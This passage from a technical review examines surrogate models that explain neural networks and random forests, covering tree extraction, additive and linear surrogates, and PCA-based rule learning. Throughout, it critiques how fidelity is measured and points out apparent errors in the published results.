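The same paper shows why a feature's absence from an extracted tree proves little about the original model. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from each of ten random forests that predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, and gender appeared in seven of the trees. The average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points in those seven forests, and by 0.11 to 0.32 points in the other three. An auditor who saw one of the three trees without gender might have wrongly concluded that the forest treated male and female students alike.

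### Extracting a tree without the training data

TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues both need the training data to decide which inputs to generate, and an outside auditor may not have that data. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) show how poorly a tree can imitate a network when it is fitted to random inputs instead. They trained a network to predict credit card defaults and fitted a tree to its outputs on randomly generated clients. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the generated clients but only 25.3% of real ones. Its first test was whether one monthly payment exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Nearly all the others ended up in a single leaf that predicted default.

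Their alternative, the I-Net, is a second neural network that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs a tree. To train it, they generate many artificial datasets with features drawn from several kinds of distribution, train a network on each, and collect the weights. The I-Net then learns to turn a set of weights into a feature and threshold for each node and a probability for each leaf. The loss function compares each tree's predictions with those of the corresponding network on the artificial data. Once trained, the I-Net needs only the weights of the network it explains, unlike the other methods here, which only query the network.

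On eight real datasets, mostly from banking and medicine, the I-Net's ordinary trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best of three random-query strategies. With soft trees, the averages were 92.1% and 82.8%. The I-Net did best on six of the eight datasets for each kind of tree, with two ties among the soft trees.

On the credit card data, the I-Net's tree has a fidelity of 75.8%, which is little better than a constant prediction would achieve. The failed tree predicts default for almost everyone and agrees with the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must predict default for about a quarter of clients. A surrogate that never predicts default would therefore have a fidelity of about 75%. Marton and colleagues don't report constant predictions as a baseline, so it is hard to tell how many of the other scores are also little better than one.

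### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compare six ways of extracting rules from networks on eight public datasets, with 100 runs of each. Their own method, CORTEX, builds a decision tree that penalizes mistakes on rare classes more heavily. On a set of credit records, it produced about 12 rules with four conditions each that matched the network on 87.5% of cases. An ordinary decision tree produced 38 rules with seven conditions each and matched the network on 100% of cases.

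The ordinary tree's fidelity of exactly 1 on all eight datasets, including one with 29 classes, is a warning sign. Kopanja and colleagues fitted the surrogates to the network's predictions for the test cases, and apparently scored them on the same cases. The table therefore shows how closely each method can fit the network's predictions, and fidelity on new cases would probably be lower. Even so, CORTEX's 42 rules for the 29-class dataset reproduced only 84% of the predictions they were fitted to, which gives some idea of how much a rule set of that size leaves out.

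The figures for TREPAN's size also look wrong. On every dataset, its average number of rules is between 1,505 and 1,530, with a standard deviation of about 885, and the average rises slightly from each dataset to the next in the order listed. A counter that nobody reset between runs would produce this pattern. The paper's finding that TREPAN gives the largest rule sets is therefore probably unreliable.

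*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules in a logic-programming language from networks of five designs. It reports that the rules are 92.6% to 94% accurate, and treats their closeness to the networks' accuracy as a sign of high fidelity. But two models that are both 94% accurate can disagree on as many as 12% of cases. State and colleagues instead measure agreement on held-out data. They find that a surrogate tree matches a boosted tree ensemble on 92.1% of cases, and that a deeper tree would match it more often but give more complicated rules. The surrogate and a tree trained on the real outcomes both classify one person correctly, but the surrogate's rule uses education while the other tree's rule uses age instead.

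Putting a formula in each leaf instead of a constant can improve fidelity without growing the tree. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that fit a linear model in every leaf. The splits are meant to capture interactions between features, and the linear models to capture the rest. For example, an ordinary tree needed eight leaves to exactly match the earlier function $3x_1+2x_2+x_3+x_1x_2$, where every input is either −1 or 1. A tree with linear leaves needs only one split, on $x_2$, because the function is linear on each side.

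One of the four algorithms, SLIM, tries every possible split, fits a linear model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. This is slow, and it tends to favour features with many possible thresholds. The other three, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, use a statistical test to choose the feature, then look for a threshold.

The largest recent comparison, in *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 methods, 11 simulations and 67 real datasets, and measures agreement on held-out cases. The methods explain random forests, and no benchmark of similar breadth seems to exist for networks. Most of the methods use only the forest's predictions, so an analyst could apply them unchanged to a network.

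For numerical predictions, SLIM came closest to the forest on 23 of 28 datasets. A plain linear model beat SLIM on only three, but was among the best three methods on 14. A forest's output is a sum of steps, which should be easy to copy with ordinary trees, so the advantage of linear leaves may well be larger for networks with smooth outputs. The comparison favors SLIM in one respect, because it counts only splits, not the coefficients in the leaves. With the bank's forty features, a tree with five linear leaves could contain 205 numbers.

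For classification, inTrees had the best average rank over 39 datasets, but it selects branches from the forest itself, so it can't be used on a network. The next best were CTree, here with a constant in each leaf, and ordinary CART, both fitted to the forest's predictions. On present evidence, an analyst with a classification network might as well start with a standard tree learner. However, these learners are all greedy, and the 12 methods didn't include the exact solvers that Vidal and Ferry recommend for surrogates.

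The results also suggest that a surrogate does not always have an advantage over a tree trained on real outcomes. Mairhöfer and colleagues fitted their surrogates to the forest's predictions on the original training cases, without generating new ones. In a simulation of digits on a faulty display with extra noise features, a tree trained on the true labels agreed with the forest more often than any of the surrogates did. It was also slightly more accurate than the same kind of tree fitted to the forest.

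Mairhöfer and colleagues also compare the features each surrogate uses with those the forest uses, and the methods that agree best on predictions often do badly on this measure. In one simulation, where the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, the rules that best matched the forest's predictions used features that overlapped little with the forest's. They conclude that agreement on predictions isn't enough to justify treating a surrogate's decisions as the forest's.

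In one simulation, Mairhöfer and colleagues used 8 features that affect the outcome and 92 that are pure noise. They count it in one surrogate's favour that it used seven of the eight real features and none of the noise. But a typical tree from the forest used all 92 noise features, so leaving them out makes the surrogate a less complete description of the forest, even though it describes the data better.

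## Tests of linear and additive surrogates

A small tree is a clumsy way to describe a gradual effect. If the bank's network raises its score slightly with every extra percentage point of debt, a tree with eight leaves has to turn that slope into a few steps. An additive surrogate instead gives every feature its own curve and adds up the heights:

$$g(x)=h_0+\sum_i h_i(x_i).$$

Here $h_0$ is a constant and $h_i(x_i)$ is the height of feature $i$'s curve at the applicant's value. To explain a score, a loan officer looks up one height on each curve. In a linear surrogate, every curve is a straight line.

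In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fit such curves to networks trained on tabular data. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023) is an expanded version with a user study. The surrogate is trained to match the network's score if the network predicts a number, and its logit if the network sorts cases into two classes. The fit minimises the mean squared error over the network's training inputs, without using the true labels.

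They build the curves in two ways, with boosted trees and with splines. The boosting program takes each feature in turn, fits a small tree on that feature alone to the error left by the current curves, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It repeats this many times, and the final curves are averages over several runs. Splines are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces, fitted here with a penalty for bending. Trees follow sudden jumps better, while splines are less jagged where data are scarce. The two methods gave similar results throughout.

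Each curve in an additive surrogate is easy to read. But unlike a small tree, an additive surrogate has a curve for every feature, so a network with 46 inputs needs 46 plots unless the analyst drops some.

### Functions with known curves

Tan and colleagues checked the curves against a known answer by inventing a function, $F_1$, that is a sum of one-feature terms, such as $3x_1$, $x_2^3$ and $\exp(-2x_4^2)$. They generated 50,000 cases with ten features, each drawn independently between −1 and 1. Two of the features have no effect on $F_1$. They then trained a large network with two layers of 512 hidden units and a small one with a single layer of 8, and fitted surrogates to both. The table gives RMSEs for the tree-based surrogates.

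| | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Network against the true function | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Surrogate against the network | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Surrogate against the true function | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The bottom row comes from the 2023 version, which puts the small network's own error at 0.46 instead of 0.48.

An additive model fitted directly to the data had an error of 0.02, and its curves were almost identical to the true ones, so the surrogate's form can't explain the larger errors in the table. Where the large network's curves missed a sharp bend in the true function, the network had missed it too. The curves also helped somewhat to predict where the networks would go wrong. The large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on inputs chosen because its curves were off there, and the small network's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42 on inputs chosen because its curves were right there.

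The large network's surrogate is closer to the truth than the network is because it drops the network's mistaken interactions. $F_1$ contains no interactions, so any in the network's output are errors. The network's other errors are in its curves, and the surrogate copies those. With independent inputs, the two kinds of error are uncorrelated, so their squares should add up to the square of the network's total error. The figures in the table fit this, although Tan and colleagues don't make the calculation. For the large network, the square root of 0.12² + 0.08² is 0.144, and for the small network the same calculation gives 0.48. About 30% of the large network's squared error came from interactions that weren't in the data.

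### What happens to an interaction

If the function does contain interactions, an additive surrogate loses something real. How much it loses depends on the interaction. Suppose a network's output includes the product of two independent features with means $m_1$ and $m_2$. The product can be rewritten as

$$x_1x_2=(m_2x_1+m_1x_2-m_1m_2)+(x_1-m_1)(x_2-m_2).$$

The first bracket is a sum of one-feature terms, so the curves fit it. The last term is pure interaction. It averages to zero at every value of either feature, so no curve can capture any of it.

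The absorbed part makes the curves depend on the population. In this example, it adds $m_2$ to the slope of $x_1$'s curve. If the bank opens a branch where $x_2$ is higher on average, an analyst who refits the surrogate there will find a steeper curve for $x_1$, even though the network is unchanged.

Tan and colleagues tested this with a second function:

$$F_2=F_1+x_1x_2+|x_3|^{2|x_4|}+\sec(x_3x_5x_6).$$

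All features have mean zero, so the curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ should not change, and they didn't. Those two curves therefore give no sign that the features interact. The curve for $x_4$ did change. Averaged over $x_3$, the term $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$ equals $1/(2|x_4|+1)$, which has a sharp peak at zero, and the surrogate's curve gained that peak.

An additive model's curves can account for none of the variance of $x_1x_2$, but about 93% of the variance of $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$. Together, the pure interactions in $F_2$ have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so no additive model can imitate $F_2$ with a smaller RMSE than that. Tan and colleagues' surrogates differed from their network by 0.35, which is about the smallest error an additive model could have achieved, so a better fitting method would hardly have helped.

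Other methods also produce one curve per feature, but they divide interactions among the features differently. Partial dependence sets a feature to a given value in every case, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the network's outputs. Shapley values split a single prediction among the features and share each interaction equally between the features involved. Averaging a feature's Shapley values over all cases with the same value of that feature gives one point on its curve. Tan and colleagues consider all these allocations valid, so analysts using different methods can draw different curves for the same network.

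### Five real datasets

For their main comparison, Tan and colleagues trained a large network on each of five datasets: hourly bike rentals, a lender's risk scores, a physics dataset called Magic, pneumonia patients, and credit records from the scoring company FICO. They compared their surrogates with partial dependence, averaged Shapley values, and averaged gradients (each feature times the slope of the network's output, averaged). The table gives the RMSE against the network, in units of the score for the first two datasets and of the logit for the others.

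| Method | Bikes | Loans | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curves (trees) | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fitted curves (splines) | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The fitted curves have the lowest error on every dataset, as expected, because they are the only ones fitted to minimise it. When inputs are independent, partial dependence curves are already the best additive fit, apart from a constant. The large gaps on the loan and Magic data are therefore probably due to correlated features, which lead partial dependence to evaluate the network on combinations that rarely occur. On the FICO data all the methods had similar errors, and on the bike data only averaged gradients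 did much worse than the rest.

Averaging also makes Shapley values much less accurate. On the loan data, the values for individual cases predicted the true scores with an RMSE of 1.99, close to the network's 1.91, but the averaged curves had an RMSE of 5.10.

These errors are hard to judge because Tan and colleagues don't report how much the networks' outputs vary. We can at least convert the errors in logits into probabilities. An error of 0.35 on the pneumonia data can change a predicted probability of 50% to 59%, and an error of 1.75 on Magic can change it to 85%. The Magic curves are clearly more accurate than the alternatives, but they still describe that network poorly.

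On the bike data, an additive surrogate misses the interaction between the hour and the type of day. Rentals peak at 7–9 am and 5–7 pm on working days, but in the middle of the day on weekends, and adding one curve for the hour to another for the type of day can't express this. The network's RMSE against the true rentals was 0.38, and the surrogate's was 0.98. The part of the network's output that the surrogate dropped had an RMS size of 0.92. If that part were unrelated to the network's mistakes, the surrogate's error would be √(0.38² + 0.92²), or about 1.00, which is close to the actual 0.98. The surrogate was therefore dropping something the network had correctly learned about rentals, whereas on $F_1$ it had dropped mistakes.

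Adding a surface for each important pair of features reduced the surrogate's RMSE against the true rentals from 0.98 to 0.60. The same change reduced RMSE from 2.35 to 2.13 on the loan data and made almost no difference on the pneumonia and FICO data. Twelve features have 66 possible pairs, so an analyst who adds surfaces freely will soon have too many plots to study.

Tan and colleagues also fitted sparse linear surrogates, which sometimes did nearly as well as additive surrogates made of curves. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the pneumonia data, the linear surrogate scored 82.1%, the additive surrogate 82.2% and the network 82.2%. On the FICO data, all three scored between 79.1% and 79.5%. By this measure, the networks' curves and interactions contributed almost nothing on these two datasets. On the Magic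 data, the linear surrogate scored 86.9%, the additive surrogate 90.8% and the network 94.1%.

### Small networks and large ones

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the small network of 8 hidden units, and concluded that smaller networks are easier to imitate but yield less accurate explanations. These are the results for the tree-based curves:

| Dataset | RMSE against small network | RMSE against large network | Accuracy, small network's curves | Accuracy, large network's curves |
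|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes | 0.64 | 0.92 | RMSE 1.00 | RMSE 0.98 |
| Loans | 1.15 | 1.74 | RMSE 2.82 | RMSE 2.35 |
| Magic | 1.12 | 1.78 | AUC 90.4% | AUC 90.8% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.35 | AUC 82.0% | AUC 82.2% |
| FICO | 0.21 | 0.15 | AUC 79.4% | AUC 79.4% |

Four of the five small networks were easier to imitate, though some of the difference may be due to scale, since a large network can produce more extreme logits. Accuracy was substantially lower only on the loan data. It was also clearly lower on $F_1$, but there the small network was harder to imitate (0.14 against 0.08). These results make sense if a larger network gets closer to the true function, which would make it less additive when that function is full of interactions and more additive when the function is additive. A high fidelity score can therefore mean either that a network has learned a simple task well or that it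 is too limited to learn a complicated one.

### Planting a pattern for the curves to find

The true curves are unknown for real data, so Tan and colleagues planted patterns in the data. For the pneumonia data, they trained a network on blood oxygen and respiration rate after sorting both into ranges that medical experts had chosen. They then fitted the surrogate using the original, continuous measurements. Its curves still had steps at the expected places, which could only have come from the network's outputs. Curves for a network trained on the continuous values lacked this pattern. The evidence is limited to plots for two features, but the test is more demanding than a fidelity score because a surrogate could match most outputs and still put the steps in the wrong places.

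Tan and colleagues raised the number of rentals in the bike data by one unit wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The new humidity curve had a bump of the right height in the right place. They then doubled rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, and left the "feeling temperature", which has a correlation of 0.988 with the real one, as it was. This test went less well, because a bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and feeling temperature.

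They conclude that additive explanations spread effects across correlated features. But the network was also free to use either temperature, and it may have learned to use both. The curves don't show whether the network uses both features or the surrogate splits one feature's effect between them. To find out, an analyst would have to query the network with one temperature changed and the other fixed, even though such weather hardly ever occurs.

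FICO expected each of 16 features in its data to push the predicted risk in one direction only. The surrogate's curves agreed for all but one, the number of months since a customer last opened an account. Risk should have fallen as this number grew, but the curve rose. To check this curve, Tan and colleagues varied the feature directly in the network's inputs. The prediction rose for 70% of customers, so the curve matched the network's behavior for the average customer but not for a large minority.

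They also fitted curves to a medical network at successive stages of training. Much of the overfitting seemed to be unjustified confidence, with the logits growing too large in both directions, whereas they had expected overfitting to make the curves bumpier.

### What readers take from a curve

In the user study, 50 people with some training in machine learning or a related field each saw one surrogate of the bike network. Twelve saw five curves, and twelve saw a tree of depth four that used the same five features. Nine curve readers described the morning and evening peaks, but no tree readers did. Four curve readers and one tree reader found an error in the data, where spring and winter were swapped. The curves were slightly more accurate, with an RMSE of 1.07 against 1.16 for the tree.

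Simple linear formulas were the quickest to read but misled readers most about the network. Of the six people who saw a formula with two features, five correctly worked out how a change in temperature would alter the prediction, compared with only a third of those who saw the five curves. But all six also said that demand rises with the hour of the day, which is what the formula shows, because a linear formula can't reproduce the two daily rises and falls in the network's predictions. The groups were small, so the proportions are rough, but this error follows from the surrogate's linear form.

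### The linearity score

Eshbaugh measures how much of a network's behaviour a linear model can capture. The linearity score is the R² of the best linear surrogate in predicting the network's output. Eshbaugh compares three models on each dataset: the network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's output, and a linear model fitted to the true labels.

One test used data from a known function, $y=x\sin x$ for x between −4 and 4, with a little noise added. The network fit the labels well (R² = 0.98), but its linearity score was −0.01. The function is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and predicts no better than the average. An additive surrogate could still reproduce this network with a single curve, because the network has only one input, so a linearity score near zero doesn't mean that a network is hard to explain.

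The insurance result is more surprising. The network's linearity score was 0.92, but the surrogate's R² against people's true medical costs was only 0.67, below the 0.78 of the linear model fitted directly to the costs. Eshbaugh infers that a surrogate can imitate a network closely but miss what makes the network accurate, and can even do much worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

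Part of this result is guaranteed, because no linear surrogate can beat the best linear predictor of the labels on the same distribution. If a network's advantage over linear models comes from curves and interactions, a linear surrogate will lose all of it. (TREPAN's trees did beat trees fitted to the labels, but neither kind was the best possible tree.) It is surprising, though, that the surrogate was so much worse than the linear model fitted directly to the labels.

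### Checking the insurance result

The following check is not in Eshbaugh's paper. It uses only the published scores and a fact about least squares.

Let b be the best linear predictor of the labels y, and g the best linear surrogate of the network f, both in squared error over the same inputs. Write P for the operation of taking the best linear approximation, so $b=Py$ and $g=Pf$. This operation respects subtraction, which gives

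$$b-g=P(y-f).$$

The linear surrogate and the direct linear model differ only by the linear part of the network's error. If the network underestimates costs by $100 for every year of age, the surrogate does too. If the network's errors have no linear trend, the two models are identical, however nonlinear the network is.

The leftover error $y-b$ is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, so the squared errors add up:

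$$R^2(b,y)-R^2(g,y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(y-f))^2\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}.$$

The right-hand side can't exceed the network's total squared error, $1-R^2(f,y)$. The same argument works for additive surrogates, which is why the squares added up for $F_1$.

An August 2025 version of Eshbaugh's paper gives scores to four decimal places and includes two more datasets, one on concrete strength and one on California house prices. The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the others.

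| | Insurance | Concrete | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity score | 0.919 | 0.666 | 0.697 |
| R² of network on labels | 0.867 | 0.859 | 0.791 |
| R² of direct linear model on labels | 0.784 | 0.594 | 0.576 |
| R² of surrogate on labels | 0.666 | 0.582 | 0.566 |
| Linear part of network's error | 0.118 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Whole of network's error | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Linear share of the error | 89% | 9% | 5% |

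The concrete and California figures look normal. The insurance figures would mean that nearly all of the network's error was a linear trend. Adding a linear correction to the network could then raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.985.

Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because training on squared error tends to remove this kind of mistake, which is the easiest kind to remove. The linearity score makes the explanation even less likely. The nonlinear part of the costs is 0.216 of their variance, and under this explanation the nonlinear part of the network's error would be only 0.133 − 0.118 = 0.015. The nonlinear part of the network's output would then be at least (√0.216 − √0.015)² = 0.117. But a linearity score of 0.919 means that only 8.1% of the output's variance is nonlinear, so its total variance would have to be at least 0.117/0.081, or about 1.44 times the variance of the real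 costs. A well-fitted model's predictions normally vary less than the outcomes, because they leave out the noise.

Sample size doesn't explain the gap either. The dataset covers 1,338 people, and a linear model of it has about ten coefficients. Estimating them from roughly a thousand cases should lower R² by about 0.002.

The identity holds exactly only when the analyst fits and scores the models on the same cases. On a separate test split, the leftover error $y-b$ can correlate by chance with the difference between the two linear models. If Eshbaugh held out a fifth of the people, this would typically shift the gap by about 0.02 in either direction, far too little to explain a gap of 0.118.

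The insurance surrogate's score of 0.6659 in the text of the August 2025 version is a copying error. It matches the linearity score for concrete to four decimal places. The tables in the same version give the insurance surrogate an R² of 0.7835 against the true costs, almost the same as the direct model's 0.7836. Over five runs, the surrogate averaged 0.7832, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. With an R² of 0.7835, the linear part of the network's error is about 0.0001, and the required variance of the network's output falls to 0.85 times that of the costs, which is ordinary.

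The 2026 workshop version nevertheless has 0.67 in its table of results. That number is almost certainly wrong. It also served earlier as an example of how weak the error inequality can be, but the mistake does not affect the inequality. Eshbaugh writes in the abstract that surrogates do worse than direct linear models "in several cases". With the corrected figure, the gaps are 0.0001, 0.012 and 0.010, so there is no good evidence here that imitating a network makes a linear model noticeably less accurate. Eshbaugh's poster for the workshop, held at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, leaves out the insurance result.

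The identity also makes the linearity score fairly predictable. Suppose the network's errors have no linear trend and are uncorrelated with its predictions, as one would hope after good training. Then the surrogate equals the direct linear model, the variance of the network's output is $R^2(f,y)$ times that of the labels, and the linearity score is

$$R^2(g,f)=\frac{R^2(b,y)}{R^2(f,y)}.$$

This ratio is 0.90 for insurance, 0.69 for concrete and 0.73 for California, and the actual scores are 0.92, 0.67 and 0.70. An analyst who knows how well a linear model and a network predict the labels can therefore estimate the score to within about 0.03 without fitting a surrogate. A large departure from the ratio would be worth investigating because it would suggest that the network is making systematic errors.

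### Incomes outside the training range

The identity compares models on a single distribution, so it gives no such reassurance when the inputs change, as in the earlier California example, where the network trained only on the middle 80% of incomes. Eshbaugh's full results also cover the poorest tenth.

| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's RMSE on prices | Surrogate's RMSE on prices | Difference |
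|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 | +0.128 |
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 | +0.199 |
| Top 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 | −0.086 |

The low-income results in the top row complicate the finding that the surrogate was more accurate than the network at high incomes, where the network extrapolated badly. The surrogate's fidelity at low incomes was less than half its fidelity at middle incomes, yet replacing the network with the surrogate reduced accuracy less at low incomes. Fidelity was therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy in either direction.

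Eshbaugh reads the low score as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear at low incomes. That may be right, but poor districts probably also have a narrower range of predicted prices, which lowers R² even if the absolute gap between surrogate and network stays the same. Reporting the RMSE between the surrogate and the network in each income group would separate the two explanations.

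## Tests of surrogates built on principal components and other derived inputs

A bank's forty features may overlap a good deal. Income, savings and credit limit tend to rise together, and a small surrogate has no room for all three. An analyst can combine features into a few new inputs instead of dropping some, and fit the surrogate on those inputs. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA).

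PCA starts from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of features varies together, and finds its eigenvectors:

$$\Sigma v_j=\lambda_j v_j.$$

Each $v_j$ is a list of weights, called loadings, with one per feature. An applicant's value on component j is the weighted sum $v_j\cdot x$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of that sum across applicants. The first component is the direction in which applicants differ most, and each later one is the direction in which they differ most that is perpendicular to all earlier components. Variances depend on units, so analysts usually rescale every feature to variance 1 first.

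One attraction is a smaller search. Eight components have only 56 subsets of size five, against 658,008 for forty features. Components are also uncorrelated, so each has its own share of a linear surrogate's R², which correlated features do not. If the network computes a linear function $a\cdot x$, the share of component j is

$$\frac{\lambda_j\,(a\cdot v_j)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

The numerator multiplies how much the component varies by how strongly the network responds to it. PCA measures only the first factor, because it is computed without using the network.

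Suppose that independent features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variances 9 and 1, and the network computes $f=x_1+5x_2$. The principal components are the two features themselves, and the first carries 90% of the input variance. But the output has a variance of 9 + 25 = 34, and $x_1$ accounts for only 9 of it. A surrogate built on the first component alone has an R² of 26%, while one built on the discarded second component would have an R² of 74%.

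Rescaling the inputs doesn't fix this. If income and spending are each rescaled to variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, their first principal component is proportional to their sum and accounts for 95% of the variance. If the network responds only to the difference between them, a linear surrogate built on that component has an R² of zero.

### Networks that predict which recipe someone prefers

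Fossemò and colleagues tried PCA on networks that predict which of two recipes a person would rather eat. They asked 54 people to each rank 21 recipes, taken from 100 popular ones on an Italian cooking site, in three overlapping lists of ten. That gives 210 pairs of recipes per person, each with one of three labels: first preferred, second preferred, or uncertain. A pair is uncertain if the lists contradict each other or don't connect the two recipes. They trained a separate network for each person on 157 of the pairs, and the networks were 82.7% accurate on the rest.

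The surrogates come from ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. According to ILASP's *User Preference Learning*, people have also used it to predict preferences among cars, journeys and types of sushi. Here it learns weak constraints, each of which has a priority level and adds a penalty to any recipe that meets some condition. Given two recipes, the surrogate predicts that the one with the lower penalty at the highest priority level is preferred. Lower levels matter only if the penalties are equal, and if they are equal on every level, the prediction is "uncertain".

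Fossemò and colleagues give an example of a learned theory, which amounts to this in plain words:

1. Avoid dairy in first courses.
2. If that doesn't settle it, prefer the recipe with less stewing.
3. Then prefer the more difficult recipe.
4. Then prefer the one with more meat.
5. Then prefer the one with more vegetables.

For example, a cheesy pasta dish is a first course with dairy, so it has a penalty on the top level, while a beef stew has none. The theory therefore predicts that the person prefers the stew, even though the theory's second rule penalises stewing. The rules are easy to read, but they let the smallest difference in dairy outweigh any amount of meat, whereas a network can trade one off against the other.

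ILASP searches for the theory with the lowest total of length plus the penalty for the training pairs it gets wrong. Fossemò and colleagues capped theories at five constraints. Raising the cap from one to five increased fidelity by roughly 11% to 13%, but the running time grew exponentially with both the cap and the number of pairs. They used PCA mainly to save time.

### Choosing features, or replacing them

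They used it in two ways. "Indirect" PCA keeps the original features and uses the loadings only to decide which ones ILASP gets to see. A feature i stays if, on at least one of the first n components j,

$$|w_{ij}|\ge\mu_j+2\sigma_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the feature's loading and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute loadings on that component. The first 17 components carry about 76% of the variance, and the rule then keeps 34 of 48 features. The first 8 carry about 49%, and the rule keeps 15. (These counts seem to refer to a finer list of ingredients than ILASP received, since the recipes in its input have only 24 features.)

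The preliminary version of this work, *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2022), left out the absolute value signs. Without them, the rule would have discarded a feature with a large negative loading, however important it was to the component.

"Direct" PCA gives ILASP the components themselves as inputs. The resulting theory might be a single rule, such as "prefer the recipe with the lower value on component 0". Readers can't interpret this rule without knowing what component 0 represents, so the analyst then replaces each component with the features that pass the loading test above.

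The table shows the results for global surrogates. ILASP learned from the network's answers on 45, 105 or 190 pairs, and the test used another 105 pairs.

| Inputs to ILASP | Fidelity, 45 pairs | Fidelity, 105 pairs | Fidelity, 190 pairs | Seconds, 190 pairs | Constraints, 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 66.60% | 71.62% | 64.95% | 22,211 | 5.0 |
| Indirect, 8 components | 68.19% | 73.65% | 65.78% | 6,802 | 5.0 |
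| Indirect, 17 components | 67.68% | 71.81% | 65.59% | 12,106 | 5.0 |
| Direct, 5 components | 70.98% | 71.81% | 67.17% | 9 | 1.6 |
| Direct, 10 components | 70.22% | 72.44% | 69.33% | 25 | 1.8 |
| Direct, 15 components | 68.95% | 70.22% | 66.92% | 50 | 1.9 |
| Direct, 20 components | 69.02% | 71.11% | 65.71% | 60 | 1.9 |

Using principal components greatly reduced ILASP's running time. With all the features, ILASP needed more than six hours per person on 190 pairs, and with ten components it needed 25 seconds. The smaller number of inputs can't fully explain the difference, because ILASP took far less time with 20 components than with the 15 features of the indirect method. Fossemò and colleagues think the problem is simpler for ILASP because the components are uncorrelated.

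Components may also have done well on fidelity because the networks' own inputs were the first 17 components of each recipe, not the raw recipe. ILASP's components are different, since they came from a coarser list of ingredients, but they are probably closer to the networks' inputs than single ingredients are. Components might not have this advantage with a network trained on raw features.

### What a fidelity of 70% is worth here

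Fossemò and colleagues summarize the global fidelity as approximately 70%, which looks respectable compared with a surrogate that always picks the first recipe. On average, 17.44% of a person's pairs are uncertain. If the network's answers follow the same pattern and the rest split evenly between the two recipes, that surrogate would agree with the network about 41% of the time.

The recall figures in the same results are less favorable. With all features and 190 pairs, recall is 35.47%, apparently averaged over the three kinds of answer. A constant guess would average 33.3%, since it catches all of one kind and none of the other two. Recall this low needs explaining, because the surrogate agrees with the network 65% of the time.

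The following check is not in the paper. If p is the share of the network's most common answer, plain agreement can't exceed 3p times the average recall. An agreement of 64.95% would therefore require p to be about 61% or more for a typical user, and always guessing that answer would then also score about 61% or more.

It is also possible that the reported fidelity isn't plain agreement. Fossemò and colleagues remark that class imbalance affects accuracy less because accuracy also counts true negatives. That would make sense if they scored each of the three answers as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the results. A wrong prediction is then wrong on two questions but right on the third, and a reported score F corresponds to a plain agreement of

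$$1-1.5\,(1-F).$$

If we also assume that the surrogates never answer "uncertain", this reading predicts all 21 reported recalls to within five percentage points. The table's scores of 65% to 74% would then mean plain agreement of 47% to 60%, and a constant guess would score 61% on the table's scale. Either way, the surrogates seem to beat a constant guess by about 4 to 13 points rather than by 30.

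The assumption about "uncertain" is reasonable. Fossemò and colleagues explained in 2022 that ILASP rarely predicts a tie, because a tie requires the two recipes to have equal costs on every level. A surrogate of this form will therefore miss most of the cases in which the network's prediction is uncertain.

The differences between the rows of the table are also hard to trust. Sets of 10, 15 and 20 recipes contain exactly 45, 105 and 190 pairs, and the 2022 experiments built their pairs from sampled recipes, so the 105 test pairs probably involve only 15 recipes. That is a small sample for judging whether one method beats another by two points. The same direct method with ten components and 190 pairs scored 72.1% in 2022 and 69.3% in 2026.

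Fidelity was 3 to 8 points lower with 190 pairs than with 105 in every row, although a larger sample should help. Fossemò and colleagues found that the 105-pair sample happened to be more similar to the pairs on which the networks had trained. They suspect that the networks make more errors on unfamiliar recipes, which gives ILASP inconsistent answers to learn from. If they are right, chance differences between the samples changed fidelity more than any choice of inputs did, since the largest gap within a column is 4.4 points.

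The drop beyond ten components may also be noise. Fossemò and colleagues describe it as a form of early overfitting, and extra inputs give ILASP more ways to match a few training pairs by chance. But with 45 pairs the best number of components was five, and with 105 pairs the score fell at 15 components and rose again at 20. When they trained ILASP on people's own rankings instead of the network's answers, accuracy rose steadily from 71.4% with five components to 72.4% with twenty.

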